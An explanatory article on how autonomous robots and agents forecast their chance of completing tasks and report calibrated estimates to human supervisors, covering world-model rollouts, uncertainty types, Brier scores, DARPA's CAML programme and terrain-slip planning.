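# Competency self-assessment by autonomous agents: forecasting task outcomes and reporting them to human supervisors

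## What it means for an agent to assess its own competency

In competency self-assessment, an autonomous agent (such as a robot, a drone, or a program that acts on its own) estimates how well it can do a given task under given conditions and reports the estimate to a human supervisor. The supervisor assigns the task, watches it, and can stop the agent or take over. The idea comes from robotics, where the supervisor is often far from the machine.

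Suppose a supervisor wants a ground robot to carry supplies across rough ground within 30 minutes. The supervisor's map and camera feed don't show whether last night's rain has softened the low ground, how much the battery voltage drops on a climb, or how well the robot's obstacle detector works in failing light. The robot's software has some of this information in its records of wheel slip and battery load, and it can work out more by simulating the crossing. If 80 of 100 simulated crossings end within 30 minutes, the robot can report, before it sets off, that it has about an 80% chance of arriving in time. The supervisor can then send it, wait for the ground to dry, or find another way to move the supplies.

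Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2025) point out in *Competency Self-Assessments for a Learning-based Autonomous Aircraft System* that an uncrewed aircraft may be out of its supervisor's sight, and that the supervisor receives complex sensor and telemetry data from it. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* that humans can infer each other's abilities almost without trying, but cannot do the same for machines, which succeed and fail in non-human ways. Machines also generally cannot describe their own limits.

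### Agent, context, outcome and standard

Israelsen and colleagues (2025) define the parts of the problem using the example of a self-driving truck that must deliver doughnuts through a road network while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. The task is the job that a person hands over, which here is the delivery.

The agent is the truck's decision-making software, meaning its algorithms, models and data, plus any approximations they use to reach a decision in time. The context includes the wheels, battery and processor, the starting position, the physical setting, and any changing condition that affects the task but is missing from the agent's own description of the world, such as heat or traffic. On this view, a flat tyre is a problem with the context rather than the agent. The distinction matters because the same software can go into a whole fleet of vehicles, and its competency will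 differ from one vehicle to the next.

An outcome is any result of the task that someone cares about, such as the delivery time, the number of doughnuts damaged, or whether the gang caught the truck. A competency standard is the benchmark for an outcome, such as arrival within 30 minutes. Competency evaluation compares a particular agent's outcomes in a particular context with the standard and produces a statement about the agent. A user, a designer or a separate monitoring program can evaluate the agent. When the agent evaluates itself, the result is a self-assessment.

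It follows that no agent is competent in general. Tightening the standard for the crossing from 30 minutes to 20 lowers the robot's competency, even though the robot and the ground haven't changed. Norton, Admoni and colleagues define "proficiency" in nearly the same way in *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-robot Teams*, as the probability and extent of success, within a time bound, across a set of environmental variations, relative to standards that depend on the context. Gautam et al. (2022) start with a more basic check, which is whether the robot has any set of behaviours that it could combine to do the task.

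Israelsen and colleagues also distinguish what an agent achieves from how it makes decisions. The truck might get through only because the gang's motorcycles broke down. That is a good outcome, but the truck may have planned with a poor model of the gang, or with too little computing time to find a good route, and the next delivery could go badly. Outcomes can include driving style, such as keeping a set distance from the gang. Assessing how the agent decides means asking whether its model fits the world, whether its planner searched well enough, and whether its software correctly interpreted what the user wanted. Earlier work had mostly looked at either outcomes or decision-making. A supervisor needs to know about both, because a success rate that depended on luck is a poor predictor of how the next task will go.

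### How an agent looks ahead

To forecast an outcome, an agent needs a policy and some way to predict what will happen if it follows that policy. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation, such as "cycle to work, or take the bus if it is raining".

Many planning and learning methods describe the problem that a policy solves as a Markov decision process. It has four parts: a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition model $T$ that gives the probability $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ of each next state, and a reward $R$ for each step. For a commuter, the state is the present place and time, the actions are the turns on offer, the transition model covers the chance of a delay, and the reward penalises every minute on the road. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so it does not matter how the commuter came to be at this junction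 at 8:40. The best policy maximises the expected total reward

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the doughnut example the designers take 100 points off for each step on the road and 1,000 for being caught, and add 1,000 for arrival. They call the numbers arbitrary. Changing them would make the truck bolder or more timid.

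A world model is a model of the agent and its surroundings in which the agent can simulate the task. Engineers can write one by hand or train one from data. A rollout is one simulated run of the task from start to end, in which chance events may turn out differently each time. Many rollouts together give an outcome distribution, which is the set of possible results and their probabilities. The robot's 100 simulated crossings are 100 rollouts, and the 80% comes from counting their results.

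That 80% combines two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world, such as whether a traffic light is red when the commuter reaches it, and more training data does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, such as not knowing the bus timetable in a new town, and more data can reduce it. Telling them apart helps the supervisor of the crossing decide whether to scout further. If the risk comes from loose stones that may or may not roll under a wheel, more scouting helps little. If it comes from a gully that nobody has mapped, a quick flight over the gully could resolve the uncertainty. Extra rollouts cannot replace the flight, because the gully is missing from all of them, and running ten thousand instead of a hundred only gives a more exact estimate of what the model predicts.

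### What makes a forecast good

One crossing cannot show that an 80% forecast was wrong. Judging the agent's forecasts requires a record of many forecasts and their results, and that record can be good or bad in two separate ways.

Calibration is how closely an agent's stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If the agent is well calibrated, about 80% of the tasks it gives an 80% chance of success will succeed. Discrimination is how well the agent gives higher probabilities to tasks that succeed than to tasks that fail. The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the chance that a randomly picked success received a higher probability than a randomly picked failure, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

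The Brier score responds to both. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability $p_i$ and the result $o_i$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25.

A robot can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so a single score gives a supervisor rather little information about what kind of forecaster the robot is. Suppose a robot attempts 200 crossings and completes 160 of them in time. If it forecasts 80% before every crossing, its calibration is perfect, but its AUROC is only 0.5 because it gives successes and failures the same forecast. Its Brier score is 0.16. Suppose instead that it forecasts 95% for 100 crossings on firm ground, of which 95 succeed, and 65% for 100 on soft ground, of which 65 succeed. It is still perfectly calibrated,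 but its AUROC rises to 0.73 and its Brier score improves to 0.14. If it forecasts 99% before every success and 90% before every failure, its AUROC is a perfect 1, but a supervisor who relied on the 90% forecasts would lose the supplies every time. Its Brier score is again 0.16, the same as when it forecast 80% for every crossing.

### Before, during and after the task

In *Can You Do This?*, Frasca, Krause and colleagues (2020) sort self-assessment by when it happens, a division they credit to a US Office of Naval Research funding call.

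Assessment before the task (*a priori*) helps a supervisor decide whether to assign it. The truck's dispatcher can approve the run, delay it or cancel it. When several robots are available, the same forecast helps the supervisor decide which robot gets which job.

During the task (*in situ*), self-assessment helps determine whether the agent should carry on. The agent compares its progress with the plan and estimates its prospects for what remains, and the supervisor can let it continue, change the route or take control. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* links assessment at this stage to the finer choice of how much autonomy to allow the robot at that moment. An early forecast can become outdated. In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023) describe this happening to a search-and-rescue robot when debris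 falls across its path. Repeating the full assessment at fixed intervals might catch the change, but it wastes computing power when nothing has happened.

After the task (*post hoc*), the supervisor decides what to fix, for instance whether the truck needs new software or hardware, and the agent corrects its records. In the system that Frasca and colleagues demonstrated on a small humanoid robot, the robot stores a probability of success for each action. It updates that probability each time it completes the action and uses the new figure in its next forecast.

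The first of these decisions separates self-assessment most clearly from explainable AI, the research that tries to show people why a system did what it did. Israelsen and colleagues object that explanation methods usually assume the agent can do the task, and so don't address whether anyone should assign it. For the supervisor at the edge of the rough ground, an estimated 80% chance of success is more useful than a full explanation of one of the robot's past turns. Norton and colleagues see the two fields as overlapping, with neither containing the other, because a robot can report its chance of success without giving reasons, and an explanation of an algorithm's limits may not show whether the algorithm will be useful for the task at hand.

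### Where the field comes from

In 2015 Hutchins and colleagues proposed that autonomous systems should show their operators a level of self-confidence, based on the boundaries of their competency. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment (2022)* notes that experts had to assign these values in advance for every scenario the system might meet, which is impractical unless the scenarios are few and known. In the 2022 framework, called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, the agent computes its own confidence across five factors, using information it already produces while planning.

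*Project Is Funded with $7.5M Grant from U.S. Department of Defense* (Aguirre, 2018) describes SUCCESS, a five-year project at Carnegie Mellon, Tufts, Brigham Young and UMass Lowell that aimed to give robots methods and metrics for judging their own performance. The papers by Frasca and by Norton came from groups at these universities.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, followed in January 2019 with its Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme. DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019) explains the aim with the example of a passenger choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One car distinguishes people from objects with 90% accuracy and has done so more than 1,000 times. The other is 99% accurate but has made fewer than 100 attempts. The example is good because it reports experience alongside performance, which gives the passenger a hint of the epistemic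 uncertainty. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence*, four contractors shared $20.9 million, with three years for research and a fourth year for demonstrations on military platforms.

The contractor BAE Systems delivered the first software in July 2020. According to Avionics International's *Understanding Competencies of Machine Learning Systems and Building Human-AI Trust* (2020), the software sorted past conditions into topics such as "dark" or "rain", measured how far the present scene differed from them, and alerted the operator when the difference was statistically significant. Detecting unfamiliar conditions is less informative than forecasting failure, because a robot may cross unfamiliar ground without trouble.

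*Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022), published two years later, gives the most informative figures. The test case was a neural network that judged distances to obstacles for a simulated car, using 80,000 images in rain, snow, dusk and other conditions. More than 95% of the time, the BAE system identified the conditions that governed the network's competency. In 90% of trials, it correctly predicted which internal "strategy" (a group of similar activation patterns) the network would use. Its performance estimates scored 99% for fidelity when it used its full, complicated description of each case, but 80% when it summarised over a few combinations of conditions, which is the version a busy operator would be able to read. These are a contractor's results for its own system, on one network in one simulator. The paper bases fidelity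 on the Brier score but does not explain how it converts that score to a percentage, so the figures cannot be compared with Brier scores from elsewhere.

Other teams produced research tools. In *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio (2022) of the contractor SRI International measured, among other things, how decisively a trained agent chose its actions in the video game StarCraft II, though a decisive agent can still be wrong. Charles River Analytics trained an agent in a simple grid world, where it learned to keep well clear of obstacles on slippery floors and to take the shortest path on normal ones. According to the company's *Scientists Teach Artificial Intelligence Agents to Know Their Own Strengths*, the team could recover such strategies from the agent's behaviour alone. DARPA also funded the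 2023 work by Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir.

It is harder to establish whether the demonstrations on military platforms took place. In March 2023, the U.S. Department of Defense's *CAML* (2023) still described the systems in the future tense ("will have"), and DARPA's programme page, *CAML*, now marks the work complete but lists no results. The documented outputs are software, simulation studies and a set of methods, some of which university groups have developed further.

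Since late 2025, researchers have begun to measure how well agents built on language models predict their own success. The definitions apply to these agents because Israelsen and colleagues define an agent by its algorithms, models and data, and count chatbots among autonomous systems. The method is harder to apply because a robot's planner usually has an explicit world model in which it can simulate a task many times, whereas a language model asked for its chance of success typically just outputs a number.

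## Forecasting how a task will turn out

For an agent that has a world model, Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022), in *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models*, set out the forecasting procedure step by step:

1. The agent takes one real observation of the present state, $s_0$. It gets nothing more from the outside world until the forecast is finished.
2. The agent's own policy chooses an action.
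3. The world model holds a probability distribution over possible next states, and the program draws one of them at random.
4. The policy responds to that simulated state, the program draws another, and so on until the task ends or time runs out. This is one rollout.
5. The agent returns to $s_0$ and repeats the run $N$ times.
6. It reduces each rollout to the outcomes that matter to the supervisor, such as arrival time, and counts how often each one occurred.

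The policy chooses the action at every step, so the forecast is specific to one agent, and an agent with a bad policy will get a forecast of poor results even in easy conditions. The policy can also make the forecast require a lot of computation. Acharya and colleagues used a planner that generates many candidate action sequences at each step, simulates them all in a separate planning model, and keeps only the first action of the best one. With 100 candidates per step, a rollout of 100 steps contains 10,000 smaller simulations.

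Suppose the robot at the edge of the rough ground runs 100 new rollouts and records every arrival time. Sixty take 24 minutes, 25 take 28, ten take 36, and in five the robot bogs down and never arrives. It scores those five as 60 minutes. The mean is

$$\frac{60\times 24+25\times 28+10\times 36+5\times 60}{100}=28\text{ minutes},$$

which is inside the 30-minute limit, yet 15% of the rollouts miss it. A supervisor who heard only the mean would have no hint of this. The mean also depends on the arbitrary 60. If the robot scores the lost runs as 120 minutes, the mean rises to 31, and if it leaves them out, the mean falls to about 26. Whatever number stands in for "never", 85 of the 100 rollouts arrive in time. Even the 15% hides something the supervisor would want to know, because ten of those rollouts deliver the supplies six minutes late and five lose the robot.

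### Where the world model comes from

A hand-written world model is a set of physical equations. *ProTerrain* (Raja, Agishev and colleagues, 2025) uses a physics engine that treats a vehicle as a rigid body made of mass points. The engine calculates the force at each point from the height, stiffness, damping and friction of the ground below, then solves for the vehicle's motion. A simulator like this needs no record of past missions, and it still applies on slopes steeper than any the robot has climbed, as long as the equations hold there. However, it takes engineers time to build and requires measurements of the ground, which may not be available. At the crossing, for example, no one has measured the stiffness of last night's mud. Any effect the engineers left out of the equations is also missing from every rollout.

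A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network trained on recorded trajectories. Engineers can build one without understanding why the wheels slip, but they have to collect the trajectories, and the forecasts get worse where those are sparse. Raja and colleagues combine the two approaches by using a network to estimate the terrain from camera images and the hand-built engine to compute how the vehicle moves over it. This seems the natural way to combine them when the physics is known but the terrain is not.

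Some methods avoid most of the simulation. When a task is a chain of skills, such as grasping one object and pushing another with it, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) estimates a success value for each skill and multiplies them. A planner that maximised this product nearly matched the success rate of an "oracle" planner that ran forward simulations against the true result. The product takes little compute, but it gives only a chance of success, not a distribution of arrival times. Israelsen and colleagues also pair simulated behaviour with surrogate models of performance to make assessment practical across many contexts.

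### A learned model with memory

The learned model that Acharya and colleagues built in 2022 is a recurrent variational autoencoder. An autoencoder has two halves. During training, an encoder compresses what happened at each step into a few numbers, called latent variables, and a decoder uses them to reconstruct the next state. The training loss for one step is

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(s_{t+1}\mid s_{0:t},a_{0:t},z_t)\big]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[q(z_t\mid s_{0:t},a_{0:t})\,\|\,p(z_t)\big],$$

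where $z_t$ stands for the latent variables. The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction. The right-hand term penalises latent variables whose distribution $q$ strays from a simple one, $p$, chosen in advance. The weight $\beta$ rises from 0 to above 1 during training, which helps to prevent the network from collapsing onto a narrow range of outputs.

After training, the encoder is no longer needed. To simulate a step, the program draws latent values from the simple distribution, and the decoder converts them into a next state. Each draw gives a different state, and the states can form complex patterns, including two separate clusters. This is useful when a robot's arm either strikes a ball or just misses it, because the average of those two outcomes would describe neither one.

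"Recurrent" means that the network carries a summary of the whole rollout from step to step:

$$p(s_1,\dots,s_T\mid s_0;a_0,\dots,a_{T-1})=\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}p(s_{t+1}\mid s_0,\dots,s_t;\,a_0,\dots,a_t).$$

In a Markov model, each factor would depend only on $s_t$ and $a_t$. The difference matters when the state omits something important. In one test, the researchers varied the strength of a simulated arm between 50% and 100% and hid it from the model. A model without memory in effect draws a new strength at every step, so strong and weak steps cancel out within each rollout, and all the rollouts resemble those of an average arm. A model with memory can keep the arm weak throughout a rollout that begins that way, so its forecast retains the full spread of results.

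The researchers compared the recurrent autoencoder with a probabilistic multilayer perceptron, which draws each next state from a bell curve without any memory of earlier ones, and a deterministic recurrent network, which has memory but always predicts the same future. The tasks were CartPole, where a moving cart balances a pole, and Pusher, where a two-jointed arm pushes a ball to a target. Each Brier score below comes from a test set of 1,000 forecasts, which the researchers also broke down by condition.

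| Task and condition | Recurrent autoencoder | Probabilistic, no memory | Memory, deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, average | 0.145 | 0.218 | 0.312 |
| CartPole, no noise | 0.118 | 0.123 | 0.139 |
| CartPole, noisy actions | 0.175 | 0.313 | 0.485 |
| Pusher, average | 0.088 | 0.199 | 0.162 |
| Pusher, no noise | 0.084 | 0.246 | 0.139 |
| Pusher, noisy actions | 0.119 | 0.140 | 0.206 |
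| Pusher, hidden arm strength | 0.060 | 0.211 | 0.141 |

On the noisy CartPole, both rival networks scored worse than the 0.25 that a constant 50% forecast would get. The hidden-strength row is the best evidence for memory, because even a deterministic network with memory beat the probabilistic one without it. The memoryless network also gave mostly extreme probabilities on Pusher, as one would expect if its rollouts bunched together. The comparison shows that memory and randomness both help, but it provides less evidence on whether an autoencoder is the best way to combine them, because neither rival had both.

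An agent can use the same rollouts to estimate the chances of several outcomes. From 100 simulated runs of one Pusher set-up, the researchers estimated an 83% chance that the ball would reach the target within 15 seconds and a 4% chance that it would exceed 0.8 metres per second. They trained the model on random actions so that it would not be tied to one task or policy. However, the "real" environments were themselves simulators with only 4 and 12 state variables, many fewer than a physical environment such as a muddy field would have.

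### Uncertainty in the model itself

The 2022 model captured only aleatoric uncertainty. If its training data contained no wet ground, its rollouts over wet ground could agree closely and all be wrong. Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2023), in *Learning to Forecast Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainties over Long Horizon Trajectories*, added epistemic uncertainty with an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the same task. The networks tend to disagree more where data are scarce, so their disagreement measures the uncertainty that comes from a lack of data.

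The difficulty is to avoid counting the same uncertainty twice. A generative model trained on too little data can treat its own errors as randomness in the world, and adding the ensemble's disagreement on top would then inflate the total. The 2023 method therefore trains the ensemble first. For each recorded trajectory $y_{\text{true}}$, it picks one network $m$ at random and subtracts that network's forecast:

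$$\epsilon=y_{\text{true}}-\hat y_m.$$

An autoencoder then learns the distribution of these leftovers. To make a forecast, the program takes one network's prediction and adds a randomly drawn leftover. The split is imperfect because an error shared by every network in the ensemble ends up in $\epsilon$ and looks like chance. The autoencoder also has some epistemic uncertainty of its own, as the paper acknowledges.

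The researchers tested the method on Pusher and on a simulated drone whose payload weight they hid from the model, using 250 scenarios each. In both tests, the method forecast whether the agent would reach its target in time. On Pusher, its score improved from 0.072 with full training data to 0.061 with a tenth of the data. Having less data is unlikely to have helped, and with 250 scenarios the difference may be noise. On the drone, the score worsened from 0.190 to 0.245 when the researchers cut the training data. Always forecasting 50% would score almost exactly the same, so the low-data drone forecasts were of very little use.

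An autoencoder of the type tested in 2022, trained on the raw trajectories, had a Brier score of 0.391 on Pusher with full data and 0.272 on the drone. The 2022 score on Pusher was 0.088. The success criteria and test conditions had changed, so the scores are not directly comparable, but the difference suggests that a forecasting method's Brier score is not fixed.

*EMPIRIC* (September 2026), a successor, represents the uncertainty in the simulator's settings. The robot keeps a range of plausible values for the physical parameters and the present state. It simulates a plan once for each draw from that range and uses the results to estimate the plan's chance of success. It can also look for an experiment that should narrow the range. The ground robot could similarly drive a metre onto the soft ground and back before it gives a forecast.

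### World models that generate video

Much of the 2026 work on learned world models predicts camera images instead of a short list of state variables. The model generates a video of what the robot would see, and a person or another AI system judges whether the video shows success. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) defines the aim as agreement between a policy's success rate in the real world and its success rate in the model, usually across a set of policies. This differs somewhat from forecasting the outcome of a single mission.

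The main correlations between predicted and real rates are high. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two lie exactly on a rising straight line. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports 0.877 from 50 simulated and 20 real runs per policy, and its simulations also broadly reproduced how each policy failed. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 from 540 evaluations. However, the model in that experiment received the policy's action sequence along with the first image, so the policy never had to respond to the generated scene. A forecast made before departure has no such sequence. The 0.983 correlation is also calculated from only six points, one per policy.

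Predicted success rates can correlate strongly with real ones and still be too high. In *ProWorld* (2026), where the policies did respond to the generated images, the correlation was 0.95, but the fitted line for predicted success (y) against real success (x) was $y=0.82x+10.53$ in percentage points. A policy that succeeds 20% of the time would be predicted to succeed about 27% of the time, or about 34% if the training data contained no failures. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) likewise found that tasks were easier inside both models it tested than in reality. *DreamTrue* (2026) traces much of the error to invented grasps, where the video shows the robot holding an object that it missed. Further training reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. The overestimation is dangerous for a supervisor because it is largest for the policies that fail most.

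Individual attempts are harder to predict than success rates. *Skeleton-Grounded Latent Action Model for Robot World Models* (2026) describes a model whose predicted success rates differed from the real ones by an average of 4.8 percentage points, over seven policies and 105 episodes, but which reproduced only a third of the real successes. The reported percentages are consistent with three successes reproduced out of nine. With so few successes, always predicting failure would have given an average error of only 8.6 points.

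Quality also depends on how the model is trained and run. In *Physical Canvas* (2026), supervising the model on the state of the scene raised the average correlation with real success rates from 0.60 to 0.89. Video models refine each image over several sampling steps, and using fewer steps takes less computation. When *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) cut the number to two, models trained only to reconstruct images ranked two robot policies in the wrong order, while models trained to make their internal states predictable over time ranked them correctly. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) warns that even convincing rollouts can have broken physics, or scenes that barely change when the robot's actions do. This evidence suggests that video models can help a supervisor choose between robots, but are a weak basis for an 85% forecast about one crossing.

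### From wheel slip to arrival time

For a ground vehicle, much of the uncertainty in traverse time comes from the wheels. NASA's Opportunity rover spent more than six weeks stuck in rippled sand on Mars, an example cited by Endo, Taniai and Ishigami (2026), in *Deep probabilistic traversability with test-time adaptation for uncertainty-aware planetary rover navigation*. They measure slip as the share of the commanded speed that the vehicle loses. If the commanded speed is $u_{\text{ref}}$ and the actual speed is $u$, then the slip $s$ and the time $t$ to cover a distance $d$ are

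$$s=\frac{u_{\text{ref}}-u}{u_{\text{ref}}},\qquad t=\frac{d}{(1-s)\,u_{\text{ref}}}.$$

A stretch that takes 5 minutes without slip takes about 6 minutes at 20% slip, 10 at 50% and 50 at 90%. At 100%, the wheels turn but the vehicle doesn't move. Because travel time rises more and more steeply with slip, the crossing has a cluster of ordinary times, a few late arrivals and some rollouts that never finish. For the same reason, the robot should not average the slip before calculating the time. If half the rollouts have no slip and half have 50%, the mean time for the stretch is 7.5 minutes, but the time at the mean slip of 25% is only 6.7.

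Endo and colleagues predict slip from overhead colour images and the slope of the ground. Ten networks each give a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$ for the slip between neighbouring squares of a map, and the total variance splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(S)=\underbrace{\frac{1}{10}\sum_{m}\sigma_m^2}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{10}\sum_{m}(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

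In simulated Mars-like terrain, the rover had to cover at least 128 metres at a commanded speed of 0.1 metres per second, which would take about 21 minutes on flat ground without slip. On familiar terrain, it succeeded in 98% of runs, and the successful runs averaged 24.6 minutes. On terrain that was steeper and more darkly shaded than the training maps, the average error in predicted slip rose from 8.7 to 16.3 percentage points, and the success rate fell to 87%, compared with 66% for a planner that ignored uncertainty.

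The earlier method in *Risk-aware Path Planning via Probabilistic Fusion of Traversability Prediction for Planetary Rovers* (Endo, Taniai and colleagues, 2023) reached 69% on the same difficult maps. It classifies the ground by type, then mixes the slip curves of the possible types according to their probabilities. Ground that is probably firm but possibly loose sand therefore gets a distribution with two peaks. The planner uses the average of the worst tail of that distribution, so the possibility of sand affects the plan even when it is unlikely. The method's main weakness is its classifier, which often misclassified the ground because of the dark shading.

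Both planners choose a route using a deliberately pessimistic slip value. The 2026 planner adds two standard deviations to its mean estimate. The resulting travel time is meant for comparing routes and will usually be too long as a prediction. To forecast arrival, the robot would instead draw a slip value for each stretch from the distribution, add up the times, and repeat. The 2026 tests measured slip errors and mission success, so they don't show how accurate such arrival forecasts would be.

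### Why delays on different stretches belong together

Adding up the stretches raises the question of whether their delays are related. To isolate the effect, leave out the rollouts in which the robot gets stuck and divide the crossing into four stretches, each with a mean of 6 minutes and a standard deviation of 1.5. The total has a mean of 24 minutes. If every pair of stretches has correlation $\rho$, the variance of the total is

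$$4(1.5)^2+12\rho(1.5)^2=9+27\rho.$$

With independent delays ($\rho=0$), the standard deviation is 3 minutes, and the 30-minute limit is two standard deviations above the mean. Under a normal approximation, the chance of exceeding it is 2.3%. This chance rises to about 10% at $\rho=0.5$ and to 16% with fully correlated delays ($\rho=1$), where the standard deviation is 6 minutes. The expected arrival time is the same in each case. A robot that assumes independent delays when they are fully correlated would therefore understate the risk about sevenfold, even if it forecasts the mean and each stretch correctly.

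Rain softened all four stretches on the same night, so we should expect them to be correlated. A world model without memory also wrongly treats the steps of a task as independent when it draws a new arm strength at each one.

Independence is attractive because it makes the arithmetic easy. Fowler, Er and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-SPECT*, plan missions in which a drone visits a series of points and recharges on a ground vehicle. They assume that travel times between different pairs of points are mutually independent. Their program can then store one mean and one variance for each leg, add them up, and approximate the chance that a flight outlasts the battery as

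$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\bar\tau-\hat\mu}{\hat\sigma}\right),$$

where $\bar\tau$ is the time limit, $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the total, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the four stretches this gives the 2.3%. The algorithm multiplies success probabilities across all the flights to keep the risk for the whole mission below a limit set by the user, and it runs in polynomial time, which means that computing time grows manageably with the size of the mission.

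The model accounts for wind, so a wind that the planner knows about can shift the means. But an error in the wind estimate would affect many legs at once. The errors could partly cancel on a round trip, because a headwind on the way out may be a tailwind on the way back. They would add up over several legs in the same direction, and the risk could then exceed the promised limit.

Other researchers keep the correlation by sampling whole pieces of terrain. If a program has an uncertain height for every 10-centimetre square of ground and draws each height separately, it produces an unrealistically jagged surface. A table of how every square's height relates to every other's would solve this, but Raja and colleagues calculate that the table would fill more than 2 gigabytes for a modest map of 128 by 128 squares. They instead draw random noise for each square, scale it by the predicted uncertainty,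 and blur the result with a fixed filter, so that neighbouring heights rise and fall together. The physics engine then simulates the vehicle driving over each sampled surface.

Treating neighbouring squares of ground as correlated gave an average trajectory error of 0.64 on recordings of tracked robots in mud, tall grass and undergrowth, against 0.72 with independent squares. The gap was much wider when the researchers trained only on the shape of the ground (0.66 against 2.43). A model with no uncertainty did about as well as the correlated one on this measure (0.66 in both cases), so the benefit lies in having a usable spread of trajectories. That spread was still poorly calibrated, with calibration error falling only from 0.56 to 0.54, where zero is perfect. The experiments treated only height as uncertain and used fixed estimates for friction and stiffness. A filter that links neighbouring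 squares would also miss changes that affect the whole route, such as a night of rain softening the ground.

In *ProTrav*, Zuo, Prágr and colleagues (October 2026) sample whole surfaces because averaging the input hides the bad cases, as it does with slip. Where a ditch is hidden from a laser scanner, the average of all plausible surfaces is often flat, so a planner that measures slope on this average map will treat the ditch as safe ground. Measuring slope on each sampled surface and then averaging gives a higher value, because most of the surfaces contain some drop or rise.

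In simulated tests beside a partly hidden cliff, a planner using the average map succeeded in two of ten attempts on one route and none of ten on the other. Using sampled surfaces instead gave eight successes on the first route but still none on the second. Adding a penalty for uncertainty raised the count to nine on each route. The method scores each patch of ground by its shape alone and does not estimate travel times. In one outdoor trial, the robot started too close to a mound of loose soil and chose to drive up it, and the human supervisor stopped the run because the soil offered little grip.

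### How many rollouts are enough

Even a perfect world model gives only an estimate from a limited number of rollouts. If the true chance of failure is $p$, the chance that ten independent rollouts all succeed is $(1-p)^{10}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/10}\approx 0.26.$$

Ten rollouts without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. With 100 such rollouts, the bound falls to 3%. At the crossing, if the true chance of missing the limit is 15%, the supervisor will see no misses in about one in five batches of ten rollouts.

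The 100 rollouts in the example give a better estimate, but it is still rough. Fifteen misses in 100 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 23%. Halving the width of that range takes about four times as many rollouts. The robot also needs more than 100 rollouts to catch rare disasters. It must run 299 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one event that happens once in 100 crossings.

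Real trials are far harder to run than simulated ones, so the records used to check world models are often even shorter. *Persistent Robot World Models* used 11 simulated and five real runs for each combination of task and policy. If all five real runs succeeded, the result would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

With an ensemble, the number of networks matters as well as the number of rollouts. A thousand rollouts spread over ten networks cover only ten versions of how the ground might behave. Suppose one in 20 plausible models of the soft ground would predict that the robot gets stuck. If the ten networks were independent draws from those models, there would be a 60% chance that none of them predicted it. The robot needs more networks to lower that chance.

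## Turning a forecast into a confidence value

The robot's 85% chance of crossing within 30 minutes does not distinguish between a slightly late arrival and a lost robot. Israelsen and colleagues propose a different summary, the outcome assessment, which compares the expected margin on the good side of the competency standard with the expected margin on the bad side. It includes information the percentage lacks, but it is easier to misread.

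### Setting the standard

To define a competency standard, a supervisor chooses an outcome, decides which direction is better, and sets the threshold between acceptable and unacceptable. At the crossing, the outcome is the arrival time, earlier is better, and the threshold is 30 minutes. The threshold may come from the user, a company policy, an engineering specification or a professional body. For the doughnut truck, Israelsen and colleagues suggest standards such as a tolerable share of damaged doughnuts and a tolerable number of police tickets and complaints.

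The exact wording of the success criterion matters. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, a ground robot had to reach its goal within 60 seconds of autonomous driving, and the clock stopped whenever the software was calculating its confidence. Stopping the clock suits an experiment, but a supervisor waiting for supplies would count that time too.

A person sets the threshold, so the agent cannot raise its score by changing it. But the score is only as sensible as the threshold that person chooses, and Israelsen and colleagues expect that finding evaluators who are knowledgeable and impartial enough could take a lot of work.

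### Why the agent's own reward is a poor standard

A planning agent already has an estimate of its expected total reward, which it tries to maximise. Israelsen and colleagues give several reasons not to declare the agent competent merely because this estimate exceeds some minimum, convenient as that would be.

The expected reward is an average, so it can be the same for very different sets of outcomes. With the doughnut truck's rewards and no discounting, a truck that always arrives after 12 steps scores −200 (1,000 points for arrival, less 100 for each step). A truck that arrives after three steps half the time (700 points) and is otherwise captured by the gang after one step (−1,100) also averages −200. A dispatcher who saw only the expected reward couldn't tell whether the truck was certain to arrive or had an even chance of being captured, because points for a quick arrival can cancel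 points lost to a capture.

The reward scale is also arbitrary. If the designers multiply every reward by ten, the truck drives exactly as before, but its average rises from 100 points to 1,000, and it now passes a standard of 500 that it used to fail. In practice, designers adjust rewards until the agent behaves as they want, so the numbers may mean nothing to a dispatcher. A full check would also need a minimum for every state the agent could be in, including many it will never reach.

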